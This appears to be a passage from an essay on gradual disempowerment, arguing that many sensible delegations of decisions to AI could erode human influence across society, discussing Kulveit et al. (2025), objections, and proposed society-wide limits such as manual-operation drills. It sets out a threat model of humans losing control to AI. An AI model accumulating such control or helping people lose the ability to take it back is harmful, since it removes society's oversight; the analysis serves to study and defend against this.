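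The case for passing control to AI is convincing for narrow tasks with measurable results, where people can take control back. It does not extend to setting society's goals or to deciding whether people may take back powers they have delegated. Granting an AI system either of these powers is not delegation in the usual sense, because a person who delegates can change their mind.

Decisions handed to AI can be hard to take back. A comment on the LessWrong post *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* points out that preserving human institutions is probably not enough, because they can atrophy. A ministry that has used AI to plan every budget for 15 years may still have the legal right to plan one without it, but no staff who know how.

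### Gradual disempowerment

This erosion can begin without anyone deciding to hand over control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could lose influence through many small steps, even if no AI system ever rebels or seeks power.

The argument starts from the claim that large institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions have needed them. Firms have needed workers and customers, states have needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and culture has needed people to make it and pass it on. This need gave people influence, because they could strike, emigrate or refuse an order. As AI takes over the work, institutions could do well while needing people less, and the pressure to look after people would weaken.

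States that live on oil revenue are a partial comparison. Their governments have less need to bargain with taxpayers, and some have treated their citizens badly. A government that got most of its income from a few AI companies might be in a similar position, and it might also have automated police and administration.

The changes could also reinforce one another. Companies that grow rich through automation can buy political influence and use it to get laws that favour more automation. If people get their news and advice mostly from AI systems, they may come to see each step as natural.

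People could gradually lose control even if every step were sensible and no single year looked like a loss of control. A hospital might use AI to schedule operations because patients wait less, a bank might let it approve loans because fewer borrowers default, and a ministry might let it draft regulations because it misses fewer errors. If people handed over 5% of the important decisions they still made each year, they would have about 60% of them left after 10 years, 36% after 20 and 8% after 50.

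Thresholds for a single model would miss this, because a developer tests whether its model can evade a monitor or build a weapon. The hospital's scheduler and the bank's might both be modest, well-behaved models that pass every test. But society has come to depend more on all of these models together, and no developer measures that dependence or could control it alone. This is a passive loss of control across society as a whole. According to Castro, the historian Yuval Noah Harari has a similar fear, that within 5 to 20 years people may no longer understand finance, politics or science.

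One good objection to this argument is that aligned AI would help people defend themselves. If everyone had an honest and capable AI adviser, the advisers would notice the trend and suggest remedies. This would reduce ignorance but might not relieve competitive pressure. A bank's adviser may warn that the whole sector is becoming too dependent on AI, yet also correctly tell the bank that it will lose business if it alone holds back.

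Some think people could keep their influence even if they lost their jobs, because they would still have their votes and property. Governments listen to retired people, for example, even though they don't work. But retired people live in societies that still depend on workers, many of whom expect to retire. Nobody knows whether legal rights would protect people as well if institutions depended on very few of them.

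Another objection is that machines took over most farm work in rich countries without leaving people powerless, because people moved to work that machines could not do. This is good evidence about partial automation, but much weaker evidence about AI that can do nearly all work, including whatever new jobs appear.

A final objection is that the real danger is other people, not AI. If a few owners of AI companies gain the influence that everyone else loses, this is an old problem that competition law, taxes or public ownership may address. That could well describe the early stages. But Kulveit and colleagues worry that the owners themselves may also have to delegate more and more to AI to keep up with rivals, until they are in charge only in name.

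The objections make gradual disempowerment less certain, but they do not show that existing thresholds would detect it. Because it would happen slowly, people would have years to notice and respond, but there might never be an incident alarming enough to make them do so.

### What a society-wide threshold would need

A threshold for this danger would have to limit society's dependence on AI, and the capability of any particular model would matter less. It would first need something to measure. Counting decisions is a poor start, because a million routine approvals may matter less than one budget. Three other quantities seem more useful:

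- **Time to take over:** how long people would need to run an essential service safely without its AI systems.
- **Power to change a decision:** how often a person who challenges an important AI decision gets it changed when they should.
- **Bargaining power:** how far public revenue, security and administration still depend on the cooperation of many people.

Governments could use drills to test whether institutions can still work without AI. They might require a hospital to run without AI for 72 hours once a year, and bar it from automating anything further if it failed. Citizens' bargaining power is much harder to quantify, and a government that was becoming less dependent on its citizens would have the least reason to publish a figure.

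The threshold would also have to add up risks across sectors. Suppose hospitals, banks, power companies and ports each have a backup plan that needs 400 engineers, and all four plan to call on the same 1,000 people. Each plan passes its own inspection, but only two sectors could recover at once, because three would need 1,200 engineers. If all four use the same AI model, one fault could stop them all at the same time.

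Finally, an institution would need the authority to act when society exceeded the limit, by pausing further automation of a service or requiring employers to keep trained staff. A legislature has the best claim to that authority, since the limit concerns how people want to live. It would have to act while courts, officials and voters still had enough influence to enforce its decision. A country that acted alone might fall behind its competitors, as a single company would, so the same competition that makes each delegation to AI reasonable would also push it to raise the limit.
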